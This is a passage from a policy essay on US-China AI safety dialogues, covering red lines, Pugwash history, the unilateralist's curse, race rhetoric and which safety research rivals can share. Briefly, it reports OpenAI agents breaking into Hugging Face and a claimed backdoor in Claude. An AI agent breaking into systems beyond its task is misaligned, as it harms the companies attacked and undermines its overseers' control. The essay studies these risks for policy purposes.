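Scientists' access to senior Chinese officials is easy to document. While attending the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton met the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, who sits on China's 24-member Politburo. Yao also attended the meeting. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city's development. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) says he likely raised loss of control, but notes that the official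 accounts do not specify which risks they discussed.

The best-supported case of influence concerns red lines. Yao, Xue Lan and the former vice minister Fu Ying signed the Beijing statement in March 2024. Sessions at the Venice meeting that September covered early warning thresholds and AI safety institutes. Five months later CnAISDA, the Chinese network centred on Tsinghua, called for red lines and early warning thresholds in its launch document. Two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory had also signed in Venice, and in July 2025 the laboratory published a risk framework, written with Concordia AI, that included both.

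The same people and institutions thus carried the ideas from an international meeting into two Chinese documents, one of them from a government-backed body, though neither binds companies. The dialogues probably helped with the wording and gave the proposals some prestige, but may not have changed anyone's mind, because several of these experts were already worried.

The case that unofficial talks influenced the nuclear promise of November 2024 is weaker. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had discussed human control of nuclear decisions before Biden and Xi endorsed it, but the United States, Britain and France had already adopted that position in 2022, so American officials didn't need the talks to give them the idea. The talks may have helped on the Chinese side, because many of the Tsinghua participants are retired officials with contacts in government, but there is no public record of this.

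Emergency preparedness has the longest record of later official statements. After Venice, the plan released at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025 included emergency response and a global framework for sharing information about threats. A year later, Xi Jinping called for "early warning and emergency response systems" in a speech quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute that wants international limits on AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that in September 2026 American officials announced plans for an incident line.

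The order of events fits the theory that the scientists had an effect, but it fits other explanations equally well. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a crisis hotline in 1963, so an official who had never heard of the Venice meeting could have thought of one for AI. Xi also had other advisers. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned publicly that July about self-improving AI, signed none of the first four IDAIS statements.

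Anthropic's Mythos model better explains what happened in 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, writes that high-level concern rose in both countries after the model's release in April because of its cyberattack abilities. The London scientists met that month to discuss attacks by non-state actors, and Bessent took up the same subject in Beijing in May. The scientists and Bessent were probably both responding to the news about Mythos.

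In October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The London scientists had recommended the same technique for biological knowledge six months earlier, but no public evidence connects their recommendation to Moonshot's decision.

The evidence suggests that unofficial dialogues have had some effect on Chinese safety documents and little visible effect on American policy. They may still have prepared people for the official talks. Edelman heard Chinese participants worry about AI and bioterrorism, which could help an American negotiator choose a subject. But there is little public evidence of this kind of benefit, and the people who run the dialogues are best placed to describe it.

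### The Pugwash precedent

Supporters often compare these meetings with the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists began discussing nuclear weapons in 1957. Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, and Noema credits it with helping to prepare the treaties on nuclear tests, non-proliferation and missile defence. Noema has an interest in the comparison, because its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, hosted the Venice meeting.

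Historians can trace some Pugwash ideas quite closely. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting suggested sealed, automatic seismic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests with fewer foreign inspectors. That December, Khrushchev offered to accept a few of these stations on Soviet soil. But the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and their 1963 treaty left out underground tests, so it did not need the stations. The scientists seem to have influenced the Soviet negotiating position without determining the result.

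Missile defence is a more disputed case. In 1964, American scientists at Pugwash argued that defences against missiles would encourage each side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier rejected that argument in 1967, but his government accepted strict limits on such defences in 1972. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that contacts among scientists helped change Soviet minds. Other factors could also explain the change, since the American defence secretary had made the same argument directly to the premier, and missile defences were expensive and unreliable. Soviet authorities also controlled which of their scientists could attend, so some of what looked like persuasion may have been the government using its scientists to send messages.

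Evangelista's work suggests one reason for hope about China. Outside ideas had few ways into the centralised Soviet system, but a leader who accepted one could quickly turn it into policy. The comparison is less encouraging about time, because eight years passed between the Pugwash argument about missile defence and the treaty, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. Persuading a head of government also may not be enough, because private companies build those models.

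### Who is missing from the talks?

The same people attend many of the meetings. Of the 32 people who signed the Shanghai statement in 2025, 21 had signed at least one of the three earlier IDAIS statements, and at least six had signed all three, according to the lists in International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. Some of them also advise on the International AI Safety Report or attend the Singapore meetings. Regular members can talk more frankly because they know each other. But five statements from overlapping groups are much weaker evidence of agreement between two countries than five from separate groups. Executives who think the dangers are exaggerated, and American officials who want to win the race, have less reason to attend.

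Participants may not be able to speak freely even in a closed meeting. Xiao writes that experts need to be able to disagree and compare methods without fearing political or regulatory trouble, damage to their reputations or difficulty travelling later. One American argument for dialogue would give a Chinese researcher good reason to say less. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, defended talking with Chinese officials because it shows Americans what China is doing and where it is vulnerable, and she mentioned exploiting those vulnerabilities.

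Companies also hold back. A researcher from Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, but in May 2026 the company refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor. The refusal is easy to defend, because the London scientists had just recommended strict access controls for models with the most advanced cyberattack abilities. An American company that shared such a model with a Chinese institution would also have faced angry questions in Congress. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, was already warning that even an official dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

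But the London scientists also wanted each leading AI country to be able to evaluate the cyber abilities of frontier systems. American testers can download and evaluate Chinese open-weight models, as they did with GLM-5.2, but Chinese testers can evaluate a closed American model only if its developer agrees. Anthropic could share test results without sharing the model, but the Chinese experts would then have to take the company's word for them.

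## How can well-meant engagement make things worse?

The most familiar danger of engagement is that a rival gains new capabilities, and Anthropic guarded against this when it refused to let a Chinese think tank use Mythos. Engagement can also do harm even when nobody leaks anything, for example by frightening a government into moving faster. Few people have worked on AI safety across the two countries, and nobody keeps a list of their failures, so much of the evidence comes from nuclear weapons, climate diplomacy and genetics.

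### Acting alone

Suppose ten people, all wanting to reduce the danger, are each thinking of sending a Chinese ministry a detailed memo on how AI could help someone design a pathogen. The memo would do more harm than good, and each person has an independent 10% chance of misjudging this. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one sends the memo is about 65%. With thirty people, it would be about 96%.

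Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The group in the example goes wrong because its most optimistic member decides for everyone, even though nobody in it is selfish.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss two historical cases. The first is the design of the hydrogen bomb, which probably only four governments knew until the late 1970s. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* then pieced the design together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. They accepted that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa. In the second case, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided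 in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, left the Manhattan Project and spent decades working for Pugwash. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether either decision was wrong.

Someone who knows about the curse can correct for it without consulting anyone. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each person's estimate of a step's value is its true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person has a 16% chance of thinking the step worthwhile. Among four people, the chance that at least one thinks so is 50%. If good and bad steps are equally common, each of the four should act only when a step looks better than +1, rather than better than 0. That cuts the chance of the harmful step from 50% to 9%. A step worth +1 would still happen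 94% of the time, because only one of the four has to estimate its value above +1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise argues that the curse does not affect everyone who can act alone.

Some people think the advice is too timid. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends those who act without waiting for permission. In an earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admit that their principle seems to condemn Galileo, as well as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers even though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected.

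The unilateralist's curse can also prevent useful dialogue. If any one of ten people can stop a useful meeting, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the meeting has only about a 35% chance of going ahead. Many people could disrupt a meeting between Americans and Chinese, including a hostile senator or an official who announces sanctions that week.

80,000 Hours applies the argument to work on China and advises against acting alone even when it seems justified. It gives no example of someone who set back AI safety this way, and there doesn't seem to be one on record. The arithmetic also assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Advocates of dialogue with China attend the same meetings and read the same papers, so when one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

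### True information that does harm

Researchers call the danger of spreading true but harmful information an information hazard, and the hydrogen bomb article is an example. AI safety work creates such hazards because the most convincing way to prove a danger is often to demonstrate it. To test whether a model helps with biological weapons, someone has to write down dangerous questions and the correct answers, and a terrorist could use that document. Even a warning without technical details carries some risk, because officials learn from it which ability foreign experts fear most, and their own military might want that ability.

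Consulting others is harder in these cases, because asking whether to share a discovery may require sharing it. Biologists faced this problem in the early 2000s, after journals published two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons. A group of journals agreed to screen papers for such material and to seek outside advice before publishing it. The procedures were not legally binding, but Bostrom and colleagues think they may have helped.

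Secrecy can also do harm, because attackers may already know about a flaw that defenders cannot repair until someone tells them about it. The London scientists proposed early access for vetted defenders as a compromise, but two rival governments would find it hard to agree on who counts as a defender.

### Warnings that speed up the race

A researcher who wants officials to take AI seriously may tell them that it will soon be extremely powerful. An official who believes this may worry about accidents, but may also ask which country will have it first.

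A warning's effect depends on its content. A warning that raises the prize for coming first can turn a Stag Hunt, where reassurance works, into a Prisoner's Dilemma, where it doesn't. A warning that a race would go badly for both sides makes each side more willing to be careful.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of a real race from the risks of talking about one. They warned that developers could cut corners on safety and that conflict could become more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage collaboration.

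The best-documented case comes from Washington. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep pace. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

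People with better motives contributed too. Under President Biden, many policymakers came to believe that AGI was close and that the first country to build it might gain lasting dominance. Officials decided that they had to keep China from building it first. According to the news outlet Transformer, two research organisations, RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, helped shape the administration's thinking. Both had received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, so the outlet had little reason to exaggerate its part. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

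The same language can weaken safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials and companies cite the race to argue for light regulation at home, while international efforts shrink to unenforceable statements of principle. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before release, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the warnings about China may not have been the reason, since his main stated objection was that it judged models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

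It is harder to show that American talk has made China speed up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's later view that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as "a fiction", which Western actors promote and often profit from. Transformer points out that China's main plan for spreading AI through the economy never mentions AGI. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not appear to be racing towards superintelligence, but fear that American talk could provoke it to start.

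No one seems to have shown that a particular Chinese plan or budget changed for this reason. The word "fiction" is also less accurate at the end of 2026, when the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the frontier and the Party's journal calls faster AI development a strategic question.

Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China who argued for safety guardrails.

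In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao makes the broader Chinese case against the word "race". She argues that talk of a race hides how much each country depends on shared supply chains and research, makes speed the priority, and leads officials to read even the other side's precautions as hostile moves. Her first point is the weakest, since countries can depend on the same chip factories and still race. The argument also suits Beijing, because the country that is behind gains if the leader slows down. But Western researchers without that interest make much the same case.

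Mythos's capabilities alarmed both governments with little help from advocates, so silence from advocates would not have kept them calm. Advocates can still choose which danger to stress. A warning that nobody knows how to control AI gives a general less reason to hurry than a warning that whoever builds it first will win. But even the first warning may fuel competition. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, argues that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete. Advocates who fear loss of control can hardly avoid describing AI as powerful, because a weak system would not be much of a threat even if nobody could control it.

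Specialists also disagree about how dangerous the race itself is. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) contrasts the fear of a fast race with the fear of a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives. If the ambiguous period is the greater danger, slowing AI development could prolong it.

### Making safety look like the other side's cause

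A Chinese researcher who repeats an American argument for slower development may appear to be serving Washington's interests. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, but also spoke against "overstretching the national security concept". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants safety cooperation limited to high-risk subjects. She argues that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models or scientific exchange, according to AI Safety in China.

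Some well-meant work reinforces this suspicion. If a foundation pays for a workshop on shared risks and also funds think tanks whose staff helped design the chip controls, a Chinese official may reasonably wonder which of the two it cares about more. Companies that warn of catastrophe and then race ahead raise similar doubts. Thorbecke suggests that Silicon Valley tone down its warnings if it does not mean to act on them.

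American advocates face the opposite accusation. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI regulation. Critics accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of a Meta-funded group said lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) suggested that Beijing was working through Sanders.

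Fear of theft makes such attacks more effective. The House committee on China titled its report on Chinese AI "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must". Xiao (2026) observes in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that such beliefs shape American policy whether or not the evidence fully supports them.

These attacks did not prevent official talks. Within weeks of the Sanders panel, Trump had agreed to a dialogue with China, which Bessent later led. Semafor reported that Andy Kim, a Democratic senator, was open to the idea and that James Lankford, a Republican, was in favour. Trump could probably agree to talks with less risk of looking naive than Sanders could, which is a reason for advocates to let officials known for toughness take the credit. The damage to Chinese researchers is harder to see, because those who decide to keep quiet about safety leave no record.

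### Promises that lower vigilance

A vague promise does harm if people relax because of it. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. FireEye, an American security firm, later found far fewer Chinese intrusions, but the decline had begun about a year before the agreement. In 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds. A company that trusted the promise and relaxed its defences would have been exposed, although a few years with fewer break-ins were still worth having.

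The worst precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments did not learn the programme's true scale until a leading scientist defected in 1989. The treaty did not cause the programme, and it gave other countries a clear rule to cite, but they could not tell from the Soviet signature whether the Soviet Union was complying.

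AI companies' promises have the same weakness. Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024. Yet only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to figures from Concordia AI that Thorbecke cites. The others may have tested their models and kept the results private, but an outsider cannot tell from the pledge whether they did.

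An incident channel that exists only on paper would be more dangerous, because an official who believes in it may not arrange another way to reach Beijing. Rendall and colleagues worry that technical success could have a similar effect, making governments complacent once AI systems seem to do what people intend. They compare this with nuclear deterrence, which people treat as permanent because it has not failed yet. This is an argument by analogy, and nobody has measured whether AI agreements make officials less watchful. Defenders of vague promises can fairly answer that precise promises often start out vague.

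### Talks as hostages

Once a government values a dialogue, its rival can punish it by ending the dialogue. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China announced its response on 5 August in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022). It cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas. One of the five was climate change, according to a translation by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute (2022).

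China suspended climate talks with the US over a visit to Taiwan, even though the visit had nothing to do with climate change. *China suspends climate talks with US* (Hou, 2022) cites a Chinese climate expert who defended the decision by saying the visit had undermined the trust that any cooperation requires. Another explanation is that China suspended the talks because Washington wanted them and would notice their absence.

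The United States has also let disputes on one subject affect its dealings on another. Perry World House's *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* traces this policy to Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, who adjusted their dealings with Moscow according to its support for countries such as North Vietnam. In February 2023, the American secretary of state postponed a visit to Beijing because of a Chinese balloon over the United States.

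A government may also use an unrelated dispute as an excuse to put off talks. When China held off a new round of arms control talks in July 2024, its spokesman blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, as Liang (2024) reports in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*. The State Department complained that China was following Russia's lead by refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes remained, according to AFP's *US regrets China decision to suspend arms talks* (2024). But Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why*, suspects there were other reasons, because earlier talks had been disappointing. If so, a more useful dialogue might have continued despite the arms sales.

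Biden and Xi agreed to resume climate talks when they met in Bali that November, about three months after the suspension. The military talks took more than a year to restart. A suspended dialogue is usually no worse than one that never began, unless people have come to depend on it. Suspension is therefore a serious problem for an incident channel, which the two governments would need most during a quarrel, but a smaller one for a yearly exchange on testing methods.

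### Safety tools that help censors and police

Developers can train a filter to stop a chatbot from explaining nerve agents by giving it examples of requests to refuse. Someone who changes the examples can train the same filter to block questions about the Tiananmen massacre. Similarly, tools that record where an image or video came from expose fakes but may also help police find the author of a satirical video. Xiao suggests that the two countries make their provenance and watermarking tools compatible and coordinate their responses to AI-made disinformation. This could help against fraud, but a government that treats criticism as disinformation could use the same tools and coordination against its critics.

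Kenneth Kidd, a geneticist at Yale, shared DNA data with scientists from China's Ministry of Public Security, and one of them worked in his laboratory for eleven months. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the ministry's scientists had used his data for comparison in research on telling Uyghurs apart from other groups, while police in Xinjiang were collecting DNA from the population on a large scale. Kidd said he had believed the scientists had their donors' consent. A research institute of the same ministry now helps lead China's national standards group on AI safety, so an American who works on standards with that group could unintentionally help the police.

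There seems to be no documented case of AI safety cooperation leading to surveillance or censorship. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility as a question to ask before helping arrange a compromise. Defenders of cooperation can also point out that Chinese companies censored their chatbots without foreign help, and that anyone can read the published methods. That is a good answer for general research but a poor one for data, training and custom tools, which made Kidd's help valuable.

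### Joining a developer to make it safer

A safety researcher who joins an AI company may find that colleagues most want help making the model reliable enough to sell. With that help, the company releases the model sooner, and its rivals hurry to respond. Suppose, using invented figures, that the researcher's work cuts the model's chance of causing a disaster from 2% to 1.5%. If the earlier release leads two rivals to test less, and the risk from each of their models rises from 2% to 2.3%, the researcher has removed 0.5 percentage points of risk at one company but added a total of 0.6 at the other two, so the overall risk has increased even though the safety work was good.

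Anthropic is the closest real case, though on a much larger scale. According to Transformer, researchers alarmed by the pace of progress at OpenAI left to found it. It now builds some of the most capable models, including the one that frightened officials in Washington and Beijing. Its defenders can argue that safety researchers need access to the best models, and that a careful company at the frontier can restrict a dangerous one, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Nobody can observe what would have happened if its founders had stayed at OpenAI or left the field.

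There appears to be no documented case in either direction for Chinese companies. 80,000 Hours thinks the path can work under leaders who already care about the risks, because attitudes are otherwise hard to change from inside. It also suggests asking whether the same thing, or something worse, would happen without you. If the company would otherwise hire another engineer, the newcomer adds little speed and might add some safety. Few Chinese developers publish test results, so such a person could help by persuading their company to publish them, which would improve safety without making its models more capable.

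### The cost of staying away

Avoiding engagement would prevent few of these harms, since American politicians would still talk about a race and Chinese censors would still build filters. It would also make accidents more dangerous. Xiao warns that one government could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and that officials would have little time to discover the mistake because such systems act so fast.

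OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that could talk to OpenAI. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether an American laboratory had lost control of a test or someone had ordered the attack. According to Thorbecke, the head of Hugging Face has wondered what would have happened if his company had not disclosed the break-in.

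A smaller dispute shows how suspicion can grow when the two sides lack contact. Xiao writes that in 2026 China's national vulnerability database reported what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba banned internal use of Claude. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and the word suggests that someone put it there on purpose, while an ordinary flaw may be accidental. Engineers from both countries could examine such a claim together, but officials with no one to ask are likely to believe the flaw was deliberate.

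Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thorbecke quotes, expects leaders without better information to "assume the worst" and believe the other side is sacrificing safety in a reckless race. In the Stag Hunt, a government that assumes this will race even if it wants to be careful, and so do what its rival feared.

Contact does not remove this danger, because either side can refuse to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. Nothing worse followed, and nobody can say how often an AI accident would lead to a crisis. But a misread accident could do much more damage than a bad workshop, and a government can want to avoid that damage without trusting its rival at all. This is the best reason to keep some contact, though it does not justify every project described as engagement.

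### Precautions that follow from the evidence

Consulting others is the easiest precaution. If each of the ten people with the pathogen memo sent it only if at least two of the others also thought that was a good idea, the chance of someone sending it would fall from 65% to 7%. That calculation assumes people judge independently, so it helps to ask people from both countries and at least one person who doubts the whole approach. When the information is dangerous, it is better to consult one or two discreet specialists than a mailing list.

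Narrow aims help with several of these problems. Xiao calls for small steps, such as exchanges on testing methods and joint exercises on accidents, because she thinks sweeping frameworks are unrealistic for now. If talks cover only a few subjects, critics have less to denounce as theft in the United States or as containment in China. Promises about a few subjects are also easier to write precisely, and officials who announce one should say what it leaves out. Thorbecke wants the talks kept apart from tariffs and chips, and Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting. Neither measure would stop a government that wanted to walk out, so both sides also need unofficial contacts that can continue if official talks stop.

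People who share hazardous information should share only as much as the purpose requires. A laboratory, for example, can report that a model crossed a danger threshold without sharing the test questions. Anyone offering a monitoring tool should first find out who will run it and what else they could use it for. If a police ministry will run it, a published paper on the general method is safer than a custom version.

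## Which safety research can rivals share?

Offering a rival a published paper is safer than building it a custom tool, but much useful safety work falls between the two. In April 2025 Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, tried to work out which technical projects rivals could share at an acceptable risk. They took four kinds of work that scientists or governments had already begun or proposed, and looked for four ways in which each could backfire:

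- **Advancing capabilities everywhere.** The research makes AI systems more powerful around the world, including in harmful ways.
- **Advancing the rival's capabilities in particular.** The partner that is behind gains more than the leader does, and the gap between them narrows.
- **Exposing sensitive information.** Researchers who want to estimate what an AI hacker could do to a country's power grid may need to know how engineers defend the grid.
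- **Giving a hostile partner an opening.** A partner could hide a backdoor in software that both sides use, or divert shared computers to harmful work.

A discovery can raise one risk without the other. If both countries learn a new training method on the same day, the leader keeps its lead but dangerous systems may arrive sooner. Bucknall and colleagues note that this could be a reason for a country to avoid some research even when working alone.

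Universities and companies already have rules for working with foreign partners. Researchers may have to look for military links and check lists of sanctioned parties and controlled technology, and American companies report certain foreign investments to the government. These checks help people decide whom to work with, but are little help in judging which AI safety projects are riskier than others.

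### When safety research makes models more capable

A capability externality is a gain in what AI systems can do that comes as a side effect of safety research. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one in each pair. Developers use these choices to train a second model that scores answers, then train the original model to produce answers with high scores.

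Safety researchers helped develop this method because people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write down rules for it. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The trained models were also more truthful and produced less toxic text. The training made the models much more useful as well as better behaved, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT later that year.

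RLHF also works for whatever values the people choosing the answers hold. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that it can train a model to favour freedom and equality or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. The report also gives the example of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, largely to find evidence that it is safe. In a few cases, discoveries from this research have inspired more efficient designs, which are no safer but help developers who are short of computing power, including Chinese companies under American chip controls.

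The risk of sharing a technique depends on whether the rival already has it. Americans would protect nothing by refusing to discuss RLHF with Chinese researchers today. When Bucknall and colleagues give RLHF as an example, they cite a 2023 paper by a Peking University team on a safer version of it. RAND accepts that China's researchers will probably discover most American techniques sooner or later, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. That is a good reason to be careful with new, unpublished methods, but not to avoid discussing methods that both countries use every day.

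### How the four areas compare

Bucknall and colleagues rated each area of work against each risk:

| | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances the rival's capabilities | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a hostile partner an opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification mechanisms** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Protocols and best practices** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
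| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

**Verification mechanisms** are technical procedures for checking a claim about an AI system, its training or its hardware. For example, a verifier might check a company's claim that it trained a model on a certain dataset, without opening a broader investigation into what data the company used. The two sides can therefore agree beforehand on what the verifier will learn. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

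Researchers are working on several such mechanisms. Some want to measure how much computing power a training run used. A rival would learn little from this measurement about how to build a better model. Others use cryptography to show that a test score came from a particular model without handing over the model. Watermarks that identify AI-made images and text are another such mechanism. The most ambitious researchers want to prove mathematically that an AI system meets a specification, but their methods do not yet work for language models or complex agents.

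Verification research still has dangers. Designing a check that runs on AI chips may require detailed knowledge of those chips, and inspectors in a data centre might see its security systems as well as its computers. A dishonest partner could also build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them. Joint development gives each side more reason to trust the tools.

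In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured the force of a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. Their governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests in 1974 but did not ratify it until 1990, after the experiment had helped settle how to verify compliance. AI researchers could likewise develop verification tools before their governments have an agreement to enforce.

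**Protocols and best practices** are the only area with minimal risk in every column. They include companies' safety frameworks for handling dangerous models, a common definition of an AI incident, and standards for protecting a model's weights from theft. They also include reviews of existing research, such as the International AI Safety Report. Such documents mostly record what both sides already know, and their writers can leave out anything secret.

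The main problem with protocols is that countries use international standards to help their own companies. World Trade Organisation members are supposed to prefer international standards to national ones. Bucknall and colleagues write that Chinese actors can use this rule to justify imposing standards on foreign companies in China after pushing those standards through a United Nations telecommunications body. The researchers consider such misuse the exception. More generally, a protocol that contains nothing new may also change nothing, so its low risk is little evidence that it is worth the effort.

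**Infrastructure** covers the tools and computers that safety researchers use. Sharing government testing tools, such as Britain's *Inspect* and Singapore's *Project Moonshot*, probably reveals little sensitive information. A shared computing centre would be much riskier. It would let more researchers study very large models, but a partner could also use it to build a dangerous one. The other partners would be more likely to notice this than if that partner had used its own machines. Export controls would also be an obstacle if the centre gave Chinese researchers access to advanced American chips.

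**Evaluations** measure what a model can do or how it behaves, without directly improving it. But to find the limits of a model's abilities, testers have to draw out its best performance, and anyone can use the same techniques. In 2022 researchers in Japan and at Google found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems raised one model's score from 18% to 79%. Developers later built this idea into their products.

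Verification and protocols rate as easier to share because both sides can limit the work to things they already know or have agreed to reveal. But verification scores only half a step better than evaluations on three of the risks and no better on the fourth, backdoors, so someone who worries mainly about backdoors has little reason to prefer it. The areas are also so broad that choosing a harmless project probably matters more than choosing the right area. Verification includes both watermarks and inspections of a rival's chips, and evaluations include both tests for biased answers and tests of whether a model will help with nerve agents.

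Bucknall and colleagues reached these ratings by reasoning from technical examples and historical cases. They did not measure the risks or try to compare the benefits, and do not claim that their four risks are the only ones. They warn against taking the ratings as a reason to avoid infrastructure and evaluations. None of them lists a Chinese institution as an employer, and a Chinese official might well be more worried about backdoors in Western software.

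Researchers from both countries have since been more optimistic about evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and the Chinese testing body CAICT, counts some risk evaluations as areas of mutual interest, along with verification and risk-management standards. It compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing for customers. The comparison suits faults that nobody wants but is less apt for weapons, because a rival could use the shared information to develop them.

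### Why tests for weapons skills give secrets away

The questions and answers in a test of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons could help a terrorist, especially if they cover the steps where amateurs usually fail. A useful test of whether a model can help with nuclear weapons has to draw on weapons knowledge, which is partly why the American government runs such tests in a top-secret setting.

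Hacking tests have a further problem, because they need realistic targets. If testers copy the network of a real power company, a partner who sees the copy learns the network's layout. If they use an unpatched software flaw, the partner learns about the flaw.

RAND warns that a test of an AI model's hacking skills could also help train those skills. If the test automatically checks whether the model has broken into a practice system, a developer could let the model try thousands of times and reinforce whatever it did in the successful attempts. A more realistic test would work better for training.

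Some shared defences have the same difficulty. The Singapore Consensus recommends shared filters that keep weapons-related text out of training data. But software that recognises dangerous passages to delete them could also be used to collect them. Two governments could agree on which subjects to filter and how to check that the filtering worked, while each keeps its own list of passages.

Another approach is to run the test inside a secure computing environment. One party supplies the model, the other supplies the questions, and only the score comes out. Bucknall and colleagues report that early demonstrations suggest this can keep the test data private. Both governments would still have to trust the hardware, which would be difficult if one of them had made it. The score might also reveal something about a secret model.

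Much of the science of testing involves none of these secrets. Researchers can use ordinary questions about mathematics or cooking to study how to keep test questions out of training data, or how to tell whether a score predicts what a model will do in real use. Their findings would also improve the secret tests each country runs.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

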